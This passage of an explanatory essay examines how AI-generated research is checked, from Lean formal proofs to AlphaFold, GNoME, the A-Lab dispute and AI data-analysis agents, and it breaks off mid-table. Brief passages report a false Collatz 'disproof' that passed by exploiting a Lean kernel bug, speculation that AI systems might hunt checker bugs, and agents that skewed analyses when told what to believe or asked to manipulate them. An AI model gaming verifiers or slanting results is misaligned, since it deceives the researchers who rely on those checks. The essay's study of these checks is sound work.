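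Flyspeck confirmed a proof that was already in print. Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was not yet sure of his own proof when he publicly asked for a formal check of it in December 2020. Johan Commelin, who led the work, thought it might take more than a year, according to Quanta Magazine (2021), but the crucial part had been verified by July 2021.

### What a proof assistant checks

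Scholze's volunteers used Lean, the proof assistant behind the formal proofs of 2026. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, learned it in 2023 by formalizing a ten-page paper of his own, as Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. On paper, he could state without comment that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. In Lean, he had to find a theorem that covers this in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and specify whether each 3 was a whole number or a real number. Formalizing the paper took him nearly a month.

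Lean users get a lot of help from programs that search for steps, and AI systems now write whole proofs. However a proof was found, it counts only if it passes the kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A bug in a search program can therefore waste time but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. Numerical analysts rely on the same principle when they check an answer by substituting it back into the original equations, however a program found it.

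The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, that passed Lean's checks by exploiting a kernel bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to skybrian's forum extracts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), nanoda, a separately written checker, didn't have this bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Using two checkers with independent bugs therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against someone trying to fool them.

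In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes how developers responded by encouraging many more separately written checkers, 36 by December. He also built one, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. People worried that AI systems would look for kernel bugs instead of proofs, but Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

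A kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one its author had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

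That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy to prove is worse. If someone typed aⁿ in place of cⁿ, the statement would be that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals aⁿ for positive numbers, which is true and takes one line to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a reader would notice that the statement isn't Fermat's theorem.

A two-line statement is easy to read, but some are much longer. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions matter to the statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. This is better evidence than it sounds,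 because a mistake in the list would probably leave out a real group and make the theorem false. A proof would be much weaker evidence if a faulty definition could make the theorem easier to prove.

A formal proof can also assume something it ought to prove. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. Rute (2025), who worked on Flyspeck, wrote that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

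### AI-made proofs in prose and in Lean

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They already had answers but withheld them for about a week to give AI developers time to try the questions. The systems answered in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts had to read every line. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten answers were probably right, then withdrew one after mathematicians examined it. Google's system got credit for six, but the experts assessing them disagreed about one.

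In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. A sign error has already forced the retraction of three that had no Lean code. According to Xena Project, 290 papers came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, while its code proves a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers proved the main theorem, but someone who saw only that a paper had "Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

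The larger results of the autumn came with formal proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had asked whether speeds in a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered that they can, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI published a written proof with a Lean version. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Formal verification took another 17 hours, Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*. Outside mathematicians began reading the paper only after the verification was finished.

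The same day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released AI-assisted proofs of breakdown in related equations, including Euler's, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Lean had accepted the Euler proof on August 22, a week after they found it. They then spent weeks trying to make it readable, and Tao (2026) noted that outside events had made them publish early. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that researchers were now using Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it. By contrast, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture came sixteen years after the written one.

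On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. This is stronger than breakdown with a force, because a mathematician who may choose the force can use it to push the fluid toward breakdown. With Matei Coiculescu, they announced the same result for Euler's equations. Both proofs have machine-checkable versions. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how well "digested" they were, and put the Euler proof first because people could read it.

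A short paper can get both kinds of check quickly. Anthropic reports that in August two of its mathematicians examined a smaller result that its model Claude had found about the Riemann zeta function, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. In December the company posted a five-page counterexample, also by Claude, for the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller subspace in place, as a spinning globe keeps its axis. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed the proof checkers.

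### Seventeen million lines

The last result on Tao's list was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it, but he published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable proof.

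The Lean developers and the maintainers of Mathlib announced the next day that they had full confidence in it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), long before the proof existed, and experts in number theory had examined it.
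2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. **The code proves that statement.** The community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the whole proof.

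People did most of the first check, and machines did nearly all of the rest. The first check was also strictly independent, because people wrote the statement before the proof existed and so could not have shaped it to suit the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The code has 175,187 files, and the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a checker Breitner had only just finished, accepted it in a little over three minutes on 64. Most checks had passed by that evening, but Lean's own kernel was still checking the export. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it.

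Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, whose model had helped to find the proof. That would be worrying if readers had to take his word for the results, but he posted the files, their checksums and the commands, and others ran the same tests. However, repeating the tests takes 50 to 100 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him access to a larger one.

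Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs and all failed on this particular proof. One of them comes with a proof that it can't fail. Few published theorems have had better evidence that they are true. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still reading a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI.

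### True, but why?

Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary language, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, had the same difficulty with a proof of just over seven pages. His colleague Ryan O'Donnell gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro an unsolved problem that Conitzer had posed in 2015, with a hint about which answer to try first, and got a proof in nearly an hour. Conitzer works in the area, but he could not keep all the notation in his head or see the idea behind the argument. The two of them used the AI to look for errors and found none. Conitzer decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and he proved a slightly stronger theorem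 in two pages.

In *Even more on AI and math*, on the blog AI fails, he separates two purposes of a proof: to make sure that a statement is correct and to show why. Before computers, the best way to make sure was usually to show why. The AI's proof did neither fully, since it was in prose that no proof assistant had checked. It did help him to know which way the answer would go. But writing his own version put him behind on other work, and he doubts he could have done it without years of proving related results. He expects far more such proofs than anyone will have time to rewrite.

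Tao (2026) raised a similar worry about Navier–Stokes on September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid calculations work, so the answer would change little for them. Mathematicians cared about the problem mainly for the ideas they would need to solve it. An AI-made solution that nobody could learn from might end work on the problem without giving mathematicians those ideas.

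The four-color theorem gives some support to this fear. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, wrote in 1994 that the controversy over it had little to do with doubt and reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true. After fifty years, mathematicians still have no proof that works without a computer. The Euler result is more hopeful, since its authors produced a readable proof of a result that had needed heavy AI assistance. Mathematicians have had only weeks to work on the Riemann proof.

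De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people have said of chess and Go. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support translating all of mathematics into a formal language, because a well-organized effort could greatly expand what people can explore. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, because they think rushing would probably cause lasting damage.

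### Dividing the work among strangers

Tao's case for proof assistants rests more on helping large groups collaborate than on catching errors. In 2009 he joined the Polymath Project, in which anyone could help solve a problem through the comments on a blog. It produced a theorem, but any participant could introduce a mistake, so a moderator had to check every contribution by hand, which became more work as more people joined.

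Lean removes that bottleneck, because contributors no longer have to trust one another. In November 2023 Tao and three colleagues posted a proof about sets of numbers that have few distinct sums. Four days later he invited volunteers to formalize it in Lean. He broke the argument into lemmas (intermediate results) of about five lines each, and volunteers chose which ones to work on. One volunteer finished a task 46 minutes after Tao posted it. Tao wrote little of the code. Each contributor needed to understand only one lemma, and Lean checked that the lemmas combined into a complete proof.

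He then set out to determine which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. This involved about 22 million questions, most of them easy, but too many for a small team to answer by hand. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying that mathematicians love Lean most because it lets them work "even with people that they never met before".

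Commelin doubted that the 2023 project showed as much as it seemed to, because volunteers rush to help Terence Tao and might not do the same for anyone else. He also pointed out that hiring committees gave young mathematicians little credit for formalizing proofs. Tao offered to mention contributions in letters of reference.

AI has since made the division of labor less secure. In 2025 Sidharth Hariharan, then a recent master's student, and several colleagues split Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions into small tasks that volunteers could reserve. A start-up, Math, Inc., saw some of the project, fell silent for a while and then announced that its AI had formalized the entire proof. Hariharan's team had been saving part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. The company then formalized the proof for 24 dimensions, giving the system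 only the paper and getting back about 120,000 lines of Lean. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the company regretted how it had handled the matter and is now working with Hariharan.

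## How well do existing checks work on AI-made structures and data analyses?

To check a crystal structure or a data analysis from an AI system, crystallographers and statisticians have to compare it with deposited measurements, look for similar compounds in databases, repeat the work, or ask someone who knows the subject. They have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it.

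### Predicted proteins and measured maps

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind has published predictions for about 200 million proteins. The program gives each amino acid a confidence score of up to 100.

AlphaFold doesn't use X-ray measurements of a protein to predict its structure, so all the measurements can serve as an independent check, like the beams set aside to calculate the free R value. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, 2023) ran this check on protein structures that other laboratories had deposited between December 2021 and May 2022. They calculated electron density maps from the deposited measurements without using the deposited models, and kept the 102 best maps. They used AlphaFold predictions to get the phases, which would tend to make the maps agree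 with AlphaFold.

The deposited models still fitted the maps much better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the deposited models averaged 0.86 and the predictions averaged 0.56. Part of the gap arose because AlphaFold's predictions were slightly bent overall or had parts of the protein at the wrong angle. Correcting the overall shape raised the predictions' average to 0.67.

Proteins also change shape a little from one crystal to another. Two structures of the same protein crystallized in different ways typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the deposited models by 1.0 Å. The table shows how the error in the position of one carbon atom per amino acid varied with AlphaFold's confidence.

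| Confidence score | Median error | Atoms more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is a good guide to which parts of a prediction are most reliable, but one atom in ten is badly misplaced even where the score is above 90. Some of that is real variation, since 5% of atoms differ in position by more than 2 Å between two crystals of the same protein. The sample also overstates AlphaFold's accuracy on human proteins as a whole, because 86% of the sample's amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins.

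The side groups were less accurate. About 20% pointed a different way from those in the deposited model, and 7% clearly conflicted with the map, compared with 2% for pairs of crystals. These errors also affected the amino acids biologists care about. Of the 733 discussed by name in the papers describing the original structures, 53 (also 7%) conflicted with the map.

The deposited measurements exposed these errors, but the usual geometry checks would have missed all of them. In the predictions, 98% of amino acids had favored chain angles on the Ramachandran plot and only 0.2% of side groups had unusual shapes, compared with 97% and 1.5% in the deposited models. AlphaFold learned what proteins look like from the Protein Data Bank, so normal-looking geometry is weak evidence that a particular prediction is right.

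The predictions are very useful as starting points, though. A crystallographer can calculate approximate phases from a model that roughly resembles the protein. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this worked with AlphaFold models for 208 of 215 structures that had originally needed harder methods. AlphaFold can also use the improved model to make a new prediction, and repeating this cut the median error from 1.0 to 0.7 Å in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*.

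### Phases from a neural network

Other AI systems work on the phase problem directly. PhAI, from 2024, learned from millions of artificial structures and could recover phases from 2 Å data, while direct methods usually need higher-resolution data. It worked mainly on crystals with a center of symmetry.

*Generative crystallographic phasing through invariant relationships* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes PhiGen, which also handles crystals without a center of symmetry, whose phases can be any angle. These phases are harder to find because each one depends on where the crystallographer puts the corner of the unit cell. Moving the corner a tenth of the way along the first edge changes the phases of beams (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4) by 72°, 36° and 108°. The sum of the first two phases minus the third stays the same, because 72 + 36 − 108 = 0. Direct methods estimate such combinations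 with a formula, while PhiGen learned their likely values from about 100,000 structures.

Li and colleagues compared PhiGen with SHELXS, which uses direct methods, and Superflip, which uses charge flipping. With complete 1 Å data on simulated organic crystals, all three succeeded more than 97% of the time. At 2 Å, PhiGen succeeded on 86%, SHELXS on 26% and Superflip on 11%. On simulated powder patterns from zeolites (porous minerals), PhiGen found the framework for 84% and Superflip for 1%.

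PhiGen's task in these benchmarks was easier than solving an unknown crystal structure. Nearly all the data were calculated from known structures, and Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of damaged data. In the largest test, covering 210 space groups, PhiGen made ten attempts at each structure. Li and colleagues reported the attempt closest to the true answer, a choice nobody could make for an unknown crystal. The older programs had to pick their own best attempt.

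But a crystallographer may be able to recognize a bad attempt in another way. Li and colleagues used Superflip to try to extend four of PhiGen's attempts at the zeolite ZSM-25 to finer detail. Three were roughly right and led to nearly perfect maps. The fourth was almost unrelated to the true structure, and Superflip could not complete it. PhiGen had used data only to 3 Å, so the finer measurements were an independent check.

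*CrystalX* (2024) describes a system for the next step, which turns a rough map of a small molecule into a finished structure in seconds. Its developers compared it with AutoChem, an existing automatic program, but could not do so on thousands of published structures because AutoChem needs files straight from the instrument, which public archives don't keep.

### Predicted compounds with the elements mixed up

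In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million crystal structures that should be stable, and listed nearly 400,000 of them in a database. A compound is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, picked ten of the listed compounds at random and matched all ten to structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), though often with different elements. Ten is a small sample, but ten matches would be unlikely unless at least three-quarters of the listed compounds had such matches. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted about 42,000 compounds of radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, and doubted that anyone could use them.

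The main problem was disorder. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same sites at random. GNoME's calculations, which apply at absolute zero and ignore the effect of temperature on mixing, gave each element its own sites. Separating the elements this way lowers the symmetry, so GNoME's list had structures with too little symmetry on a much larger scale than anything Richard Marsh had found. The four most common space groups on the list, which cover 34% of its structures, all lack a center of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks one, and it covers about 1% of the structures.

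### The A-Lab dispute

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures. Software chose recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders and took an X-ray pattern of each product. Another program then fitted the expected structures to the pattern by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the models until the whole calculated pattern matches the measured one. If less than half of the product was the target, the system tried a new recipe.

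Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, a group that included Palgrave, then read the X-ray patterns off the published plots and fitted them again. They concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 products that the A-Lab paper counted as full successes, they found problems in 35, often more than one:

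- In 24, the predicted compound had its metals on separate sites, but the pattern gave no sign of this. Usually a known compound had the same elements mixed.
- In 18, the fit was too poor to identify the product.
- In 8, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3, the identification was right but someone had already reported the compound.

One of the claimed compounds was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel sit on separate sites, which would produce an extra X-ray peak near 21°, but that peak was missing. Chemists had long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the unit cell shrinks gradually from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way between the two, as expected for a random mixture with that formula.

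In other cases the X-ray pattern could not have shown whether the product was the predicted compound or a known one. Five of the products were lead antimony oxides in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. In one, the other metal was tin, which has one electron fewer than antimony, so the predicted and known compounds have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues chose the simpler explanation, that the robots had made a known variant of the pigment Naples yellow. They also cited the orange pigment whose powder pattern fitted four different models.

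Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reported that he had no doubt a person could do the refinements better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In their formal reply, an *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "new" they had meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and referees checked this work. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and called 4 inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57 targets. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.

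The two sides now disagree mainly about what counts as making a compound. The correction counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while Leeman and colleagues consider a disordered version a different material. The critics have largely won the argument over whether the compounds were new to science, because the authors no longer claim they were. The critics used expert knowledge to catch the problem, but they could make their case only because the paper included its X-ray patterns.

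The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Experts can't check every product by hand at that speed. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates part of the check. The program takes an ordered structure, works out which more symmetrical structures it could have come from if some sites held a mixture, and looks for those in the ICSD. Together, the program and the earlier manual search found known disordered versions for 22 of 35 A-Lab successes, including three that the manual search had missed. A match means only that such a compound exists, so someone still has to examine the sample.

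### A compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, ran into the same problem in 2025. Its developers used it to propose a hard material, TaCr₂O₆, which they then made in a disordered form and presented as new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, refitted their published X-ray data, starting from a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971. This lowered the mismatch score from 3.6 to 1.5, where 1 is about as good as the noise allows. In the new fit, tantalum made up 43% of the metal in the sample, closer to the known compound's 50% than to the 33% that MatterGen's developers had reported.

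The original fit had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible and distorted the estimate of how much of each metal was present. Juelsholt thinks referees should have noticed. MatterGen's developers also missed the known compound when checking whether predictions were new, although it was in the database they used. This was apparently because the elements share sites and the two descriptions of the crystal differ by a 90° rotation. Juelsholt's estimate of the composition could be off too, because the developers had not described their instrument in enough detail to correct the data properly.

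### Thirty-four predictions tested in the laboratory

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (November 2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds from three databases of calculated structures. They chose three-element compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly stable, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and compared the X-ray patterns with ordered and disordered models.

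| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A structure with elements mixed on the same sites | 11 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something they could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were entirely new. Two were already in the literature, and the other closely resembled a known compound. The team found the two earlier reports only in a later, more thorough search. The Materials Project had labeled one of these two compounds "theoretical", although the ICSD listed it.

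Three out of 34 is 9%, but this is a harsh test. A compound that doesn't form in an arc furnace might form with slower heating. Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within a well-understood chemical family, and another group that made none of 15.

Chemists could have predicted some of the failures. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a model that uses a compound's formula to estimate how likely it is to be disordered. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*, over 80% of the predicted materials in one database showed signs of disorder. For the 34 compounds, the model gave a probability above 50% to 10 of the 11 that formed with mixed elements, and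 about 20% to each of the three new ones. But it gave 20% or less to 9 of the 11 that split into several compounds. Those failed for reasons other than disorder, and only the experiment revealed the failures.

### One data set, many AI analysts

An analyst has to choose which records to drop, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, and several choices may be defensible. When researchers gave many human teams the same data and question, the teams often reached conflicting conclusions. AI agents that write and run their own code make this experiment easy to repeat.

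*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI agents that each received a data set, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate. The researchers varied the AI model and the persona, a description of the analyst for the agent to act as. On all three data sets, separate runs often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. Another AI system reviewed the methods, and 86% of the reports passed, according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later study of the same problem. Among the reports that passed, changing the model or the persona still shifted the results. A referee reading one of these reports would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

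Identical instructions can also produce different answers. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models at four levels of output randomness and found differences even between runs with the same settings. The models had one attempt at writing the code and could not fix their errors, so the results may overstate the variation in agents that can. The study also used only one task and one data set.

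In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a November 2026 study, researchers had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about how well a market works, using ten years of trades in a large US stock fund. The agents disagreed about as much as human teams do, mostly because of a few choices in their analyses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the agents measure trading costs one way and find a rise of about 2%, and the other half use another measure and find a fall of about 1%. If agents within each half differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, the choice of measure explains over 99% of the variation. Knowing about that choice would then be more useful to a reader than knowing the average of all 150 answers.

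The important choice in an analysis can be hard to find. *ForkSCOPE* reports that in an earlier experiment, researchers recovered 1,120 choices from the agents' work. About a third were missing from the list the researchers had prepared, and one of those unlisted choices changed the conclusion. Another group treats the choices that agents record as a sample and applies a form of the bootstrap to them, but this can't account for a reasonable method that no agent tried.

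An agent's instructions can also bias its conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposite prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The paper also cites two studies in which slanted wording alone had only modest effects, while explicit requests to manipulate the analysis inflated the results. Assigned beliefs may have had a larger effect than slanted wording because telling an agent what to believe is a stronger instruction.

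Repeating the analysis revealed the problem in all these cases. A benchmark like NIST's would have missed it because it tests only the calculations. But real data on voters or markets have no certified answers, so repetition measures only how much the agents disagree. To measure errors, researchers would need data with a known answer, like the resting brain scans.

### Papers by formula

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) covers hundreds of variables for thousands of Americans, and anyone can download it. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used it to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found 341 from the previous ten years. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

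Many of these papers left out other factors that affect the disease, and some used only certain years or groups without saying why. Many also did not correct for false discoveries. If someone tests 200 variables against 20 conditions, about 200 of the 4,000 tests will have a P value below 0.05 even if none of the links is real. Each of those 200 can become a paper that reports a single test, and its readers cannot see the other 3,999.

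The rise in papers coincided with the spread of chatbots that can write code and text, but a count of papers can't show how many used one. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that a respected public database gives a paper instant credibility. Checks for fabrication don't catch these papers, because the data are real. The Cambridge database can flag two crystal structures that share the same measurements, but a similar check wouldn't work for NHANES papers, because hundreds of honest ones share the same data.

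Suchak and colleagues found the pattern by comparing many papers, as investigators had done with the faked crystal structures. Because the data are public, anyone can also rerun a suspicious analysis on all the available years.

*More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, and suggests ways for editors, referees and readers to recognize them. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* sets rules for such papers and warns that the problem extends beyond NHANES. Researchers have found similar low-quality papers that use genetic data from the UK Biobank, a British health database, to argue that one trait causes another without explaining the biology.

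## What does this history predict about verifying AI-generated research?

Numerical analysis, statistics and crystallography each spent decades learning to check computer output, and five patterns recur in their histories. A pattern is a good basis for prediction if its cause is also present in AI-generated research; otherwise it is only an analogy. These three fields are a small sample, and probably too favorable a one, because they all eventually found good checks and left records of how they did it.

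### Output will outrun expert checking

The number of crystal structures grew much faster than the number of experts who could check them, because computers greatly reduced the work of solving a structure but not the work of checking one. AI has the same effect in fields where ideas are easy to generate but testing them takes an experiment.

The best current evidence is a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

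Google employees led the study, which relied on scientists' self-reports. Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. If those hypotheses are good, a longer list of them helps a laboratory that chooses well.

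Formal subjects are the main exception. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says automatic checking in languages such as Lean removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. Even the enormous Riemann proof passed most of its checks within a day. By contrast, a laboratory must make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Aldighieri and Malpassi found that early computers helped most where calculation had been the bottleneck, so AI should help least where experiments are the bottleneck.

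Even in mathematics, checking that a proof is correct is only part of a referee's job. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, an essay by machine-learning theorists, argues that peer review exists mainly to direct researchers' attention to the most promising work. Submissions to machine-learning conferences have grown many times over, and some poor papers polished by AI got surprisingly far before anyone objected. Lean could reject false theorems in these submissions, but it can't judge whether a theorem is interesting.

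### Judgment will move into tools that fewer people can inspect

At a 1960 conference, the crystallographer A. Niggli rated computing tools for availability, convenience and reliability. According to *Busting out of crystallography's Sisyphean prison*, the slide rule did well only on availability. Niggli did not rate whether users could see how a tool worked, which in 1960 they generally could. When crystallographers later left decisions to programs, another expert could still read the rules if the code was available. A language model's preference for one analysis over another comes from training, not from a rule someone wrote, so this prediction applies to AI even more strongly than it did to crystallography.

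Researchers are adopting AI tools faster than they are learning to use them. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

Researchers now also hand over judgments about what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a research direction often asked the AI to propose one, but once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. About half the scientists in the Google survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it gave them access to insights from other disciplines.

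There is also evidence that scientists keep some control. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed more expertise. The three researchers who reported this all work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and they couldn't tell from the logs whether a scientist had checked an answer elsewhere. AI may also make some tools easier to inspect, because it can explain an old Fortran program to someone who can't read it, though that person has to trust the explanation.

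### Shared formats and public data will come before good checks

Crystallography adopted a standard file format six years before automatic testing, and submitting X-ray measurements became compulsory three years before the Protein Data Bank's specialists recommended new checks. A program can't test data that are missing or inconsistently labeled, whoever produced the result, so this history strongly supports the prediction that automatic checks of AI-generated research will also depend on complete, consistently labeled data.

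The A-Lab dispute and the checking of the Riemann proof fit it too, because both depended on material that was already public.

AI-made data analyses have no equivalent yet. If an agent tried 50 analyses and reported one, the reader needs the other 49 as well as the script and the data. A full record would also include the instructions and the exact version of the model. Once the company had withdrawn the model, nobody could repeat the original run, though they could still rerun the script. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It also calls for data sets that AI agents can use easily, which could speed up checking as well as discovery.

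Public data and free software don't guarantee that anyone will check, as the chemistry journals showed.

### Errors will surface late, often when someone repeats the analysis

The table compares how long some of the errors in earlier sections took to come to light.

| Error | Appeared | Came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fold of ferredoxin I | 1981 | By 1988 | Up to 7 years |
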